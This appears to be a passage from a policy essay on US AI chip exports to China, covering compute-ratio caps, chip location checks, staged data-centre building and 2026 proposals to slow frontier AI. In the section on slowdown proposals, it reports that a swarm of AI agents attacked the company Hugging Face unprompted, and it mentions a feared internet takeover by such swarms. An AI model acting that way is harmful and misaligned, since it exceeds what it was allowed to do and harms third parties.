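A cap on total exports is a compromise between a ban and free sale. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026), which Phillips-Robins co-wrote, proposes basing the cap on the ratio of American to Chinese stocks of AI chips, weighted by chip quality. In April 2026 that ratio was probably between 9 and 12 to 1. The essay suggests a target of perhaps 8 or 9 to 1, which would allow a fair number of sales. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on competition with China, prefers at least 10 to 1 and would stop all sales whenever the ratio fell below that.

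The permitted exports are U/R − C, where U is American compute, C is the compute China would have without new American chips, and R is the target ratio of American to Chinese compute. If U is 200 units next year and C is 15, a target of 10 to 1 allows exports of 5 units and a target of 8 to 1 allows 10. By the rough formula used earlier for China's lag, the looser target would shorten the American lead from about 13 months to 12.

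The current cap of half of American sales doesn't account for the overall ratio and could allow as many as 2 million H200s, according to AI Frontiers. The essay also proposes limiting quality by approving only chips about as good as those China can already make in commercial quantities. The H200 wouldn't have qualified in April, since it had about 32% more processing power than Huawei's best chip and 50% more memory bandwidth. This limit would loosen as Huawei improved, so it would adapt to a long timeline without requiring a forecast.

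The main problem with a compute cap is that nobody knows C very well. For 2025, the Trump administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips, while SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 800,000. If C in the example were really 20, exports of 10 units would lower the ratio to 6.7, below the target of 8. Moolenaar suggests that the intelligence agencies publish an estimate every year. AI Frontiers objects that they aren't set up for this kind of commercial analysis, and that a yearly figure would let one error affect a whole year of orders. The exported chips would stay in use for years after the estimate was corrected. Releasing the quota in quarterly parts, and holding some of it back, would limit the effect of an error.

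If American companies stopped building and U came to only 120, the formula would allow no exports at all under a target of 8 to 1. Nvidia would then lose its Chinese customers just as its American ones were cutting their orders. A cap designed for a long timeline would need a lower target for that situation, or at least a minimum quota.

### Review dates, location checks and building in stages

The US government changed its policy on AI chip exports at least seven times between December 2024 and November 2026, counting the decisions to block the H20 and then allow it again. A data centre takes one to two years to build, so a developer abroad could easily have planned one under one set of rules and opened it under another. The November 2026 rule took effect within days of its announcement and departed from BIS's earlier advice on rented computing power. Morrison Foerster says some of its provisions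 were unexpected and will have major effects on a wide range of industries. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so the rule could change again.

Companies respond to changes in export controls by delaying investment, adding the risk to their prices or choosing suppliers that the US government can't control. Allied governments have to adjust their own controls each time to keep up. These are drawbacks of any policy designed to adapt constantly to new evidence about AGI.

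Fixed review dates with published criteria would help, but they would slow the government's response. A government that has promised to wait for the next review will allow some chip exports it would rather have blocked. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments would be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. A reasonable compromise is to assess the evidence often but change the rules rarely, except in real emergencies.

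A review also needs a default in case officials or legislators can't agree, and the default should be whichever outcome is easier to reverse. A ban on selling the newest chips should therefore continue until someone lifts it, and a loan-guarantee programme should end unless someone renews it.

Location verification would make chip sales to third countries safer. In one approach, a trusted server sends a chip a coded message and times the reply. Shenzhen is roughly 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, and light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the round trip between a server in Singapore and a chip in Shenzhen would take at least 17 milliseconds. A chip in the same city as the server could reply in one or two. A fast reply therefore shows that the chip is nearby, although a slow one doesn't prove that it has been smuggled.

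This method shows where a chip is but not who is using it, so it would help against smuggling but not remote access. Chipmakers would have to build the feature and keep it secure, and data centres would have to take part in the checks. The feature could also put off some buyers and would give Chinese critics who already distrust American chips a better argument for buying from Huawei.

Data-centre developers can hedge in an equivalent way by building in stages. Suppose a developer plans to spend $2.5 billion on a building and its grid connection and $7.5 billion on chips, but buys only a third of the chips at first and waits a year before ordering the rest. If demand stalls, it avoids buying $5 billion of chips that might resell for half that, saving $2.5 billion. If demand is strong, it loses a year's income from the missing chips, perhaps $1.5 billion. Waiting is the better choice on average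 if the probability of a stall is above 1.5/(1.5 + 2.5), or about 38%. A developer that puts the risk at 20% would do better on average to order everything at once, which helps to explain why companies that expect AGI soon rarely choose to wait.

Staged construction also puts more financial risk on the public than on the developer, because the utility must order power plants and lines years before the developer must order the last chips. From the start, the minimum bill should therefore cover all the power capacity the developer has reserved.

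### How policy moves the date

Government decisions and published forecasts help to determine when AGI arrives, but all these comparisons treat the date as independent of them. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Chip companies used it as a target because any that missed it would fall behind, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A forecast of AGI by 2028 can likewise attract money and researchers that bring AGI closer, although it can also alarm governments into slowing AI down.

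A race can begin because each side expects the other to race. Sullivan and Feldman think China would probably start racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence first. An American programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which they would consider for World One, might have the same effect before it had produced anything. A government that adopted such a programme because it mistakenly believed China was already racing could therefore cause China to start.

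Chip controls mainly delay AGI in China. They needn't change the date of the first AGI if an American company builds it, though they may give that company less reason to hurry. American power shortages, by contrast, delay AGI in the country that is ahead. Suppose better methods make compute four times as productive each year while the amount of compute doubles. If compute stopped growing and methods kept improving at the same rate, two years of progress would take three. A power shortage would only slow the growth of compute, but methods would probably improve more slowly too, because companies would have less compute for experiments.

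### The 2026 proposals to slow down

In 2026 several people in the AI industry began to argue for a later date for AGI. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The signatories say every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

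Amodei (2026) took up the idea in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. He feared that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that "an extra year or two" with today's models could greatly reduce the risk.

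Amodei's plan would put outside evaluators inside AI companies, have democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and then seek an agreement with China and other authoritarian states. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added proposals for legislation. He still rejects a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and he wants to keep export controls.

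Anthropic has also begun to slow some of its own work. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company has put off the first stage of training its next model until at least January. The delay is at least six weeks, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, and Amodei says no security incident prompted it. The company is also trying out a 14-day wait between training each new model and using it to research the next one. Amodei proposes writing a wait of 60 to 90 days into legislation.

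Six weeks hardly matter to a forecast of AGI, since Eli Lifland's median moved by about three years in 2026. But the effect of the waiting period depends on how fast AI is improving. The table shows how much longer each generation of models would take if work on the next one stopped completely during the wait.

| Normal time between generations | With a 14-day wait | With a 60- to 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
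| 12 months | 4% longer | 16–25% longer |
| 6 months | 8% longer | 33–50% longer |
| 1 month | 47% longer | Three to four times as long |

The real delays would be shorter, since staff could keep working with older models. But a fixed wait has a fairly small effect on development while progress is slow and a large one if AI starts building its successors within weeks. It is therefore a good hedge against uncertainty about timelines, provided outsiders can check that companies observe it. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that companies have not so far given embedded evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

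*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that a slowdown in the United States would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. This is its answer to the usual objection that China would carry on and overtake. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models are about six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if their developers couldn't follow the Americans. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to learn from models six months older, and the gap might hardly change.

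Limits on American compute would shorten the American lead. If a 16-fold compute advantage gives a 13-month lead, and the lead grows with the logarithm of the advantage, halving American compute would reduce the lead to just under 10 months, before accounting for any copying. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably slow down on its own without losing first place.

This conclusion depends on how much Chinese companies still learn from American ones. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that new safeguards have cut the data distillers can collect by 90–99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the safeguards hold, the United States will have a bigger lead and could slow down for longer without losing it, but its slowdown will do less to slow China. The length of the slowdown matters too. A few months is shorter than most estimates of the American lead.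 If the United States lost the full two years that Amodei mentions, it would fall behind on any of these estimates unless China slowed down as well.

Amodei would protect the lead with tighter export controls, and thezvi reports that he supports the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills. A slowdown would also make new controls more useful. A chip control introduced in November 2026 would probably be too late if AGI arrived at the end of 2027, but it would have time to work if a slowdown delayed AGI to the end of 2029. That delay could ruin a data-centre developer that had borrowed on the expectation of AGI in 2027, so a government that intends to slow AI should announce this before companies sign their next contracts.
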